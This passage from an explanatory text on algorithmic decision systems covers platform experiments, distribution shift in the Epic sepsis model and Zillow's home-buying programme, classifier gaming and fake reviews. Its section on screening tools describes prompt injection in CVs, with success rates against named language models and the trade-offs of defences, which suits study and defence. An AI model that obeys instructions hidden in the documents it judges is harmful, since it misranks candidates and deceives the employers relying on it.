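Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, defended such experiments on the ground that untested changes are experiments too. Facebook's ordinary ranking already determined how many happy and sad posts people saw, without their consent, and nobody measured the effect. If a company may impose either of two designs on everyone, it is odd to object when it gives each to half its users to find out which is better. In surveys that Meyer and colleagues published in 2019, people often disapproved of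 a randomised comparison between two policies even when they accepted either one on its own.

The bedtime campaign supports this defence. Because the platform randomised the boost, it could discover that the reminders were backfiring. If it had boosted them for everybody, the harm would have been larger and probably nobody would have noticed. The defence is weaker when the company would not otherwise impose one of the options, as with Facebook, which had no evident plan to remove happy posts from everyone's feed. It is weaker still when a company withholds a safeguard that it already believes in, as TikTok reportedly did for about 10% of its users. A medical trial normally has an independent committee that can stop it once one group is clearly doing worse.

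Meyer's argument also assumes that someone uses the results to help users. A company can run a test, learn that a change harms people and keep the finding to itself, which leaves users with the risks of research but few of its benefits. Facebook published the contagion study and drew criticism that it would have avoided by keeping the results private. It responded with internal guidelines and a review panel for sensitive research, but a company's own panel is not accountable to the people in the experiment.

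### What the rules require

In the United States, the Common Rule, the main federal rule on research with human subjects, covers studies that federal agencies conduct or support. It generally requires consent and review by an ethics board, with exceptions for some low-risk work. It does not normally apply to a company that tests its own product with its own money, so a university may need approval for an experiment that a platform can run without seeking approval or consent.

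European law gives platform users some protection but does not require consent to every test. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, although a user who chooses it may still be part of other experiments. Data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data, but consent is only one of several.

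The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for testing high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on the market. These systems include most credit scoring and recruitment tools. Participants generally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The provider needs an approved plan, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions would rule out testing a new credit model on unsuspecting applicants. They do not cover a lender that approves some applicants at random while using an existing model, or ordinary video feeds, which are not on the Act's high-risk list.

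## When the world no longer matches the training data

Exploration gives a system better data, but the data still describe one time and place. To learn which of the applicants it normally refused would repay, a lender might have approved some of them in 2019, but the results would reflect a year of low unemployment. When conditions change, its model's scores may become less accurate while looking as precise as before. This problem, called distribution shift, can also occur between places, as when a model trained at one hospital is used at another.

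### Three kinds of shift

Let X be what a system knows about a person and Y the outcome it predicts. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

Researchers name the kinds of shift after the part that changes.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the inputs | P(Y \| X) | More loan applicants are young and have no credit history |
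| Label shift | P(Y), how common the outcome is | P(X \| Y) | A disease is rarer in one hospital but looks the same in those who have it |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X), the relation between them | Possibly P(X) | In a recession, people with the same incomes and debts default more often |

Under covariate shift, a model can stay accurate for each type of applicant, but it was trained on few examples of the types that used to be rare. Concept shift makes it wrong even about types that were common in its training data. Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. A system can cause shift through a feedback loop, and applicants or attackers can cause it deliberately.

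Label shift changes what an alarm means. Suppose a test flags 80% of people who have a condition (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity). If 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition, the test flags 80 of them and 90 of the other 900, so 47% of its alarms are right. If only 20 have it, the test flags 16 of them and 98 of the other 980, and 14% of its alarms are right. With π as the share of people who have the condition, the general formula is

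share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

If nothing else has changed, a developer can correct a predicted risk without retraining the model. The odds of the condition, which are p / (1 − p) for a risk of p, only need rescaling:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

A patient with a predicted risk of 50% at a hospital where the condition affects 10% of patients would have a risk of about 16% at a new hospital where it affects 2%. Correcting the prediction requires a good estimate of the new share, and the correction fails if sick patients at the new hospital also look different from those at the first.

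### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of American hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

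That year, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, which is within Epic's recommended range.

| Hospitalisations | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| Without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

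Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63. Guessing gives 0.5, and Epic and its partner hospitals had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Doctors had given antibiotics on time to most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. Only 183 of them, about one for every 38 alerts, got antibiotics late.

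Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use, and that their low threshold suited a rapid response team rather than ward doctors and nurses. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. A higher threshold would cut false alarms, but it would also miss more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

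A better defence of Epic is that it and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, while the researchers also used clinical criteria. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Part of the gap between the two AUCs may therefore come from the label rather than from differences between Michigan's patients and those in the training data.

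There is also evidence that the model's performance depends on the patients. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that, among nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The Covid-19 pandemic changed the patients in many hospitals at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before the first Covid-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with alerts rose from 9% to 21%, partly because cancelled operations removed many healthier patients. But the cancellations cannot explain the 410 additional alerts a day, which must have come from sicker patients. The study did not check how many of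 the alerts were right. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained.

Michigan researchers also found that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they counted only scores from before treatment, according to Dutta and colleagues. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. If a doctor orders antibiotics at noon and the score rises at 12:15, the alert may be right, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

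### What version 2 improved

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had adapted it to their own data.

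| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 of the sepsis model outperformed version 1 at every site. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. Differences in how common sepsis is don't fully explain why performance varied between sites. MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half Michigan's, yet a larger share of its alarms were correct, because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis there, compared with 17% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects infections patients arrive with more easily than those that develop during a complicated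 hospital stay.

These figures count each patient once, but staff receive repeated alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when calculated from each patient's highest score, which for patients who developed sepsis had to come from the eight hours before onset. It was 0.62 when the scores were checked hour by hour against whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Simulating this reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later, more useful ones. The hourly results depend on the chosen time windows, but they are closer to what a nurse experiences.

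Version 2's measured performance also still depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The AUC was 0.89 by the definition used in training, 0.94 by the one for official quality reports and 0.85 by the one for public health surveillance. Even by the training definition, only 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. By that definition, the model did equally well when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics, a clear improvement on version 1. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, another sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

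Better predictions don't necessarily reduce deaths, and none of these three studies tested whether version 2 did. One earlier before-and-after study of alerts from Epic's model found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital, but staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which makes survival look better. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1, and 95 used version 2.

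### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, which publishes home valuations, also used price forecasts to buy homes through a programme called Zillow Offers. It made owners an offer, carried out light repairs and resold the homes a few months later. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. That November, it told shareholders that it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It wrote down their value by $304 million, closed the programme and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff.

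Zillow's price forecasts were too low and then too high that year. Prices rose faster than the company expected, which made resales unusually profitable, and then growth slowed. This was concept shift, because homes with the same features now sold for different amounts. Chief executive Rich Barton told investors that the errors had been far more volatile than the company had thought possible.

The cost of pricing errors grows with the number of homes a company buys. A 5% overestimate on a $400,000 home loses $20,000, and the same error on 9,680 such homes loses about $194 million. Zillow had chosen to expand rapidly while a shortage of workers was already delaying repairs, so it held more homes for longer as the market changed. Shareholders who sued the company also alleged that managers had added to the algorithm's offers to win more homes. If they did, some of the overpayment was a business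 decision that a more accurate model would not have prevented. Opendoor, a larger competitor, avoided a comparable write-down that quarter, which also suggests that Zillow's own decisions contributed to its losses. But Opendoor wrote down its homes by more than $500 million in one quarter of 2022, after mortgage rates rose, so the forecasting risk was not limited to Zillow.

### How operators detect shift, and why they miss it

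Zillow discovered its errors within months because it had to sell the homes. Operators that wait longer for outcomes can start by monitoring inputs. Lenders often use the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each category with the share in the training data:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If applicants without a credit history rise from 10% to 30%, the population stability index is 0.2 × ln 3 − 0.2 × ln(0.7 / 0.9), or about 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.25 should be investigated. Sometimes the cause is mundane. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, notes that a hospital can disrupt a model by switching laboratory equipment.

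An operator can also monitor the model's outputs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes earlier tools that use a CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations until they are too large to ignore:

S_now = max(0, S_before + this week's value − normal value − allowance)

In the pandemic figures from Wong and colleagues, about 9% of patients normally had alerts. The share was 9% in the week of the first Covid-19 case, then 11% and 15% in the next two weeks. Suppose a hospital had kept a running total of each week's excess over 10%, which is the normal share plus an allowance of one percentage point. The total would have been 0, then 1, then 6. If the hospital investigated whenever the total reached 5, it would have acted in the third week, before the share of patients with alerts reached 21%.

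Neither method can detect concept shift if the same kinds of people keep applying. Their applications resemble earlier ones and their scores stay the same, but more of them default. Detecting this change requires a calibration check, which compares predictions with outcomes. For example, the lender can test whether about 10% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% have defaulted. If the model predicts default within two years, the check on loans from January 2026 will not be complete until January 2028. Missed payments in the first few months give an earlier but less reliable warning. The lender has no repayment data for applicants it refused.

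Hospitals get outcomes sooner, but these can be misleading. The definition of sepsis in the four-system validation requires a culture and antibiotics. If both the model and the doctors miss a case and the patient receives neither, the records show no sepsis, and the model's failure to alert counts as correct. Checks can also disappear when software replaces the people who did the checking. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals can no longer audit disagreements between radiologists and the software if no radiologist reads the scans the software clears. It suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample. If one in 1,000 cleared scans is wrong, they must re-read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

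Monitoring that begins at launch can miss a model that is already failing. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a tool for diagnosing Covid-19 that had an AUC above 0.95 on public datasets but about 0.70 in hospitals. Over 19 weeks of use, its AUC stayed between 0.66 and 0.74, so a chart that used the first week as its baseline would have shown a stable tool.

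### How many hospitals monitor their models

In a national survey of American hospitals, 71% reported using predictive AI built into their health records in 2024 (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Of these hospitals, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most. Another 18% said they did not know.

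These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their models. Only 51% of hospitals responded, their own staff gave the answers, and a single review after launch counts as much as a weekly check. The wording also affects the figures. Chang and colleagues report that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI in the 2023 survey had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, while the University of Minnesota reports a figure of 61% from a separate analysis of the same survey.

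The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year. But the IHI, a healthcare improvement organisation, says that most health systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring. In the survey, three quarters of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluation. That may bring in more expertise, or it may lead each group to assume that another is checking.

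### What each response costs the person waiting

An operator that detects harmful shift can recalibrate the model, retrain it, restrict its use or withdraw it, as *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* sets out. Recalibration is quick if only the frequency of the outcome has changed. Retraining needs data on recent outcomes, and until the data arrive, the old model continues to make decisions about people.

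In intensive care, the delay measurably increases errors. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 and then applied to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, it missed about one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had originally. The researchers also adapted a model using new patients whose outcomes were still unknown. The adapted model missed about as many cases as one retrained on data up to 2016, so the newer patients' files did not make up for the missing outcomes. Retraining locally also takes a lot of data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 hospital visits, far more than a rural hospital with 25 beds could collect in several years.

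Local validation before launch avoids exposing patients to a bad model and its false alarms. Mass General Brigham ran version 2 silently for more than five months, storing scores that no doctor saw. If the model is good, patients miss the benefit of earlier warnings during those months. Replacing an old model is harder because staff already depend on its alerts, so the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied could not test both versions silently.

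A model can also abstain, giving no answer when a case looks too unfamiliar or uncertain. Suppose 900 of 1,000 benefit claimants resemble past ones, and the model misjudges 5% of these and 30% of the other 100. It makes 75 errors if it decides every claim. Passing the unfamiliar claims to caseworkers reduces the model's errors to 45, though the caseworkers may make errors of their own. If they can handle ten extra files a day, the last claimant waits ten working days. When the unfamiliar claimants are mostly recent immigrants or seasonal workers, those groups bear most of the delay. A benefits office could pay claimants provisionally while they wait, but a lender's applicants would go without a loan in the meantime.

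Epic's second model has a crude form of abstention. On the company's advice, hospitals disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. In the four-system study, between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria during that period, so the model could not give timely warning. Abstention also does not protect against concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because those cases still resemble the training data.

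The last resort is to switch the model off and rely on people. When Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, doctors and nurses were already watching the patients. The earlier validation suggests that the pause did little harm, since only 7% of patients with sepsis had received both an alert and late antibiotics. An automated benefit office may not have enough staff to take over. If it receives 500 claims a day and its remaining caseworkers can decide 100, 4,000 claims will be waiting after ten working days. Even if no more arrived, clearing the backlog would take another 40 working days.

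## Gaming and attacks

People sometimes change a model's inputs on purpose. A loan applicant may open an extra credit card because they read that it will raise their credit score. A seller may buy reviews so that an online shop recommends a product to more customers. An attacker may create thousands of accounts to corrupt a recommender's training data. The applicant has usually broken no rule, whereas the seller deceives customers and the attacker damages the service for all its users. A defence that is reasonable against fake accounts can therefore be unfair to loan applicants.

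### A cut-off that moves

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, analyse the applicant's situation as a game. The decision-maker first publishes a rule. Each person then changes their data if

value of approval > cost of reaching the cut-off

The decision-maker wants to judge people by their original data, so it looks for a rule that will still be accurate after people change their data in response. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who know the rule can raise the number by buying books that nobody reads.

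Suppose a lender approves applicants with a credit score of at least 600, because people with lower scores default too often. Half of all applicants know how to add up to 40 points to their score, at a cost of 10 per point, without becoming more likely to repay. A loan is worth 500 to each of them, so everyone in this half who starts with at least 560 gets a loan. The lender responds by raising its cut-off to 640. People who start below 600 can no longer reach it, but the lender now refuses an honest applicant with 610, whom it used to approve.

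The table shows what happens to 100 bad risks with scores spread evenly from 560 to 599 and 100 good risks with scores spread evenly from 600 to 639.

| Cut-off | Bad risks approved | Good risks refused |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 0 |
| 620 | 25 | 25 |
| 640 | 0 | 50 |

The lender makes 50 errors at every cut-off. Raising it only shifts the cost of those errors from the lender to honest applicants.

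If everybody could add 40 points, a cut-off of 640 would separate the two groups perfectly. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a similar small example where moving the cut-off from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy. But every good risk with a score below 640 would then have to buy points that don't reflect their actual risk.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can get close to the best possible accuracy when costs have a simple structure, as in the books example, where the cost of a change is the price of the extra books. For general cost structures, finding even an approximate solution is computationally intractable. The decision-maker also has to know roughly what each change costs people, which a lender would have to estimate.

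### Who pays for a higher cut-off

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what such defences do to people who deserve approval. They define the "social burden" of a rule as the average cost these people would have to pay to satisfy it:

burden = E[cost of reaching the cut-off | the person would repay]

For the 100 good risks in the example, the burden is zero at a cut-off of 600. At 640 it is about 200 each, even if all of them know how to add points. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, the burden on creditworthy people rises if a lender gains accuracy by moving its cut-off above the level that would be best without gaming. A lender that cared about both accuracy and this burden could choose an intermediate cut-off.

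The burden of raising a score to meet the cut-off can also fall unequally. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than White borrowers who repaid. A higher cut-off therefore widens the gap between the two groups' burdens, and the gap grows further if Black borrowers also find it harder to raise their scores, for example because they earn less. Milli and colleagues used real scores but made assumptions about how hard it is to raise them.

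*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which one group can change its data more easily than another. The decision-maker's best rule wrongly approves some people in the advantaged group and wrongly refuses some in the disadvantaged group, as the cut-off of 620 does in the table.

Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the lender had kept its cut-off at 600 and then paid part of the cost of adding points for the applicants who previously could not add any. Everyone can now add 40 points, so the lender can raise the cut-off to 640 and make no errors. The bad risks lose their loans, the good risks below 640 have to buy points they didn't need before, and no applicant gains anything.

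### Gaming and real improvement

An applicant who pays off a debt in response to a lender's rule actually becomes more likely to repay a new loan. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a rule can encourage this kind of effort. In their main example, a teacher sees only a student's test and homework marks. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying raises only the homework mark.

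Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to both a student's test mark and homework mark, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 5 points to that mark alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying. If both marks count equally, study adds 3 points to the final grade and either shortcut adds 2.5, so the student studies. But if study adds only 2 points to each mark, no weighting will encourage it, because half an hour of each shortcut adds 2.5 points to both. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such substitution is the only obstacle. When people cannot replace the desired effort with something that raises their measured results more, a simple weighted sum of those results is enough to encourage it.

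*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) proposes testing any rule by whether the true outcome improves, on average, after people respond to it. A rule can pass even if it uses a feature that has no direct effect on the outcome. For example, a steady bank balance may not cause anybody to repay a loan, but rewarding it can improve repayment if the easiest way to keep one is to budget better.

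In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to a rule's cut-off choose manipulation, which is easier but may fail, over improvement, which is harder but certain to work. This matters for the advice that lenders give to people they refuse. Chien and colleagues assumed in their simulation that following such advice made people more likely to repay, but advice to open another credit card would raise their scores without improving repayment.

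### Bought reviews and fake accounts

Organisations respond to scores too. *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes health insurance markets that compensate insurers according to their customers' predicted costs. Some insurers record diagnoses in a way that raises these predictions, which also distorts later ones. A hospital that switches its label from costs to diagnoses, as Obermeyer and colleagues recommended, should therefore check who records the diagnoses and what they gain from them.

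Some sellers and creators use fake customer accounts to raise their place in a recommender's ranking. Many recommenders infer a user's taste from people with similar histories, a method called collaborative filtering. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) explains the method. A simple version predicts a user's rating of a camera by averaging the ratings of similar users. If 20 similar users gave the camera an average of 3.0 and ten fake accounts with similar histories give it 5, the prediction rises to 3.7. If 2,000 genuine users had given it the same average, the ten fake accounts would raise the prediction only to 3.01.

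New and obscure items are the easiest to manipulate, including those a system is still trying out, since a handful of reactions can decide whether it drops them. Fake accounts can promote an item or lower a competitor's rating. Deleting the accounts later does not undo all the damage, because real users have already seen and clicked on the promoted item, and the recommender has learned from their clicks.

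In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a social news site one extra positive vote as soon as they appeared. This raised the comments' final scores by 25% on average, because later readers followed the first vote. Readers corrected the effect of a random negative vote, so the site was more vulnerable to promotion than to sabotage. The experiment measured public scores, not personal recommendations, but recommenders learn from such scores too.

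*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) follows Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews through private Facebook groups. The products' ratings rose briefly, and the researchers used a temporary crackdown by Amazon to show that the manipulation had a large effect on sales. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many of the products were poor. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, by which time the sellers had already made their extra sales.

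A platform knows only about the fakes it catches, so it cannot easily tell how many it misses. It can make detection harder to evade by relying on features that are expensive to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested this idea on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a review but loses money by removing the link it promotes. A classifier that took such costs into account was more accurate than a standard one, even when spammers adapted only a little. The researchers used real reviews but had to model how spammers would respond.

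### Screening tools that read instructions

Tools built on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. An employer's software sends the model instructions for judging candidates, followed by the text of a CV. The model receives both as text, so it may follow instructions that a candidate has written in the CV. Candidates can hide these instructions from recruiters who open the document. Language models can also recommend products, as Deldjoo, He and colleagues (2024) describe in *Recommendation with Generative Models*, and a model that reads sellers' descriptions is vulnerable in the same way.

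Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for hidden text in 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their software flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%. In the dataset that goes back furthest, the rate was 0.6–0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. More than 90% of the flagged CVs hid only skills, qualifications or phrases from job advertisements, not instructions. Applicants were already doing this before employers commonly used language models, probably to influence keyword searches.

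The estimate by Zhang and colleagues could be too high or too low, although they call it a lower bound. From a sample checked by hand, they estimated that 14% of the flags were false, often because of decorative text or watermark fragments. They also found no hidden text in 100 CVs that their detectors had cleared, but that sample is too small to rule out hidden text in as many as 3% of cleared CVs. They did not measure whether hidden text helped anyone get a job.

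Existing general-purpose detectors did badly at finding manipulated CVs. In a test on 10,000 CVs, 100 of them manipulated, one detector caught 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 honest applicants. Two others caught only seven and five. These detectors look for suspicious wording, but a hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills. The researchers' own method compares what a person sees on the page with the text that software extracts. The manipulated CVs in this test were ones that this method had already found.

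Laboratory tests show that hidden text can change a model's judgement. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often manipulation improved a candidate's rating, using 150 pairs of real job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles. GPT-5 Mini gave a better rating about 95% of the time with minimal reasoning and about 21% with extended reasoning. Hidden keywords, the method that real applicants prefer, were the least effective on most models. With GPT-4o Mini they succeeded in 6.6% of cases, while text that altered the job's requirements succeeded in 97.5%. Keywords may still help real applicants, because many hiring systems sort a CV into fields and match keywords before any model judges it.

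*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) later tested the effect on rankings. In pools of mixed quality, an instruction in a weak candidate's CV succeeded 93% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 46% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. It moved these candidates up by an average of 6.5 and 2.6 places respectively, pushing honest candidates down. The advantage may not last. Barach (2026) notes in *ResumeShield* that controlled experiments have found that it collapses when many candidates do the same.

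Defences made these attacks less successful but also hurt honest candidates. Mu and colleagues tried adding a warning to the model's instructions, retraining the model to recognise instructions that do not belong to its task, and doing both.

| Defence | Hidden instruction succeeds | Altered requirements succeed | Honest candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Warning | 18.8% | 80.7% | 33.7% |
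| Retraining | 16.0% | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| Both | 9.1% | 41.1% | 26.8% |

With both defences, the model accepted 42% fewer honest candidates, and text that altered the job's requirements still worked in two cases out of five. Some of the newly rejected candidates may have been unsuitable, because the models were unreliable even without the defences. Three models agreed on only 96 of 463 unmanipulated applications, and one accepted 80% of the candidates while another accepted 20%. For an employer using such a tool, this unreliability is a larger problem than hidden text, which only 1% of applicants use.

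In Barach's test, marking the candidate's text as data that the model must not obey stopped every attack in a set of 104 artificial documents, while filters alone let 16.7% of attacks through. However, he tested it on a simulated screener that he had programmed to obey only text outside the marked block, so the perfect score follows largely from the design. Mu and colleagues tested real language models and found that a model does not reliably ignore text when instructed to. All the named models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may resist attacks better, but employers would have to test that on the system they use.

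### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Many organisations try to prevent gaming by keeping their rules secret. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that FICO, which produces the most widely used American credit scores, does not publish its exact formula for this reason. Secrecy makes manipulation harder at first, but rules leak, and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. In Germany, volunteers collected people's credit reports to reconstruct the formula of the credit bureau SCHUFA. Self-published romance authors have exchanged advice in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations.

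Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that secrecy favours insiders. If the lender in the earlier example does not announce its new cut-off of 640, an applicant with 610 does not know that 30 more points would be enough, though one with a friend in the industry may.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, simulated a lender that kept its decision rule secret, using 20,222 loan records from the American lending platform Prosper. The rule was designed to withstand gaming, and applicants had to guess it from other people's results. When each applicant knew of only a few decisions, the secret rule was about nine percentage points less accurate than the same rule when published. The gap was still about four points when each applicant knew of 4,096 decisions. Accuracy fell because the lender had set a high bar, expecting applicants to adapt correctly, and many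 could not.

When applicants had little information about the secret lending rule, it refused about half of the creditworthy applicants whom the published rule would have approved. One simulated borrower would have received a loan with her original data, but she changed it because most of the people she knew had been refused, and the lender turned her down. The study used Prosper's own risk scores as a proxy for creditworthiness and simulated the gaming, so the size of the effect on real borrowers is unknown.

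Publishing a rule can even help the organisation that uses it. In Wang and colleagues' model, an employer judges applicants by a skill that makes people productive and a trait that only correlates with talent. Once the employer publishes the rule, everyone can copy the trait, so talented applicants have to develop the skill to stand out. The employer then hires more productive people, but the applicants are often worse off because of the effort this takes.

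A field experiment in Kenya gives the best measurement of how much accuracy a model loses when people know its rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, gave 1,557 people an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as some digital lenders do. Participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if an algorithm judged from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income. Standard models predicted 23% worse on average when participants knew the rule. The researchers had also paid people to change particular habits, to learn how hard each was to change. A model that accounted for this difficulty predicted only about 8% worse. Borrowers may have more at stake and more time to learn than the participants did, so the loss could be larger in real lending.

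An 8% loss of performance may be acceptable if it lets people understand decisions about them. An applicant whose file contains a stranger's debts cannot correct it without learning that those debts counted. A claimant considering an appeal needs to know which rule the office applied, and may be legally entitled to an explanation. Neither needs the whole formula. If a lender shows a refused applicant the three unpaid debts it counted, the applicant can dispute a false one, while a cheat learns little that is useful because real debts are expensive to remove.

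Secrecy is easier to justify for detecting fake accounts. If a platform published exactly how it recognises them, it would help people make more convincing ones, but it can still tell a user why it removed a review and allow an appeal. A benefit office can avoid some of the conflict between openness and preventing gaming by publishing its eligibility rules and choosing which claims to investigate at random. It would find fewer errors per investigation than if it chose claims using a good risk score, but claimants could not game the selection and the office would have no scoring formula to keep secret.

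## Why human review often fails to catch errors

Choosing claims for review at random stops claimants from gaming an agency's checks, but most errors still go unreviewed if the agency can check only a small share of its decisions. Suppose software makes 1 million decisions a year and 2% of them, or 20,000, are wrong. If the agency has staff to review 10,000 decisions chosen at random, the reviewers will see about 200 errors (2% of 10,000). The other 19,800 or so will stand, even if the reviewers catch every error they see.

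When an agency reviews a random 1% of its claims each year, the sample is much more useful for measuring errors than for correcting them. If reviewers find 200 errors in 10,000 files, the agency can be 95% confident that the true error rate is between about 1.7% and 2.3%. Reviewers can also discover recurring faults. If a defective rule misjudges 2,000 claims a year, about 20 of them will be in the sample, and somebody who recognises the pattern can fix the rule and reopen all 2,000. But if a rule misjudges only 50 people a year, the sample will probably contain none of them.

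### Four ways to choose what to review

Suppose 100,000 of the million decisions are refusals, and 5,000 of those are wrong. The other 15,000 errors are in the 900,000 grants, where the agency has paid too much, too little or the wrong person. The table compares four ways of finding these errors, assuming that reviewers recognise every error they see.

| Check | Files reviewed | Errors found | Errors missed |
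|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 200 | 99% of errors of every kind |
| Targeted at warning signs | 10,000 | 1,000, if one in ten is wrong | Errors in files that look normal |
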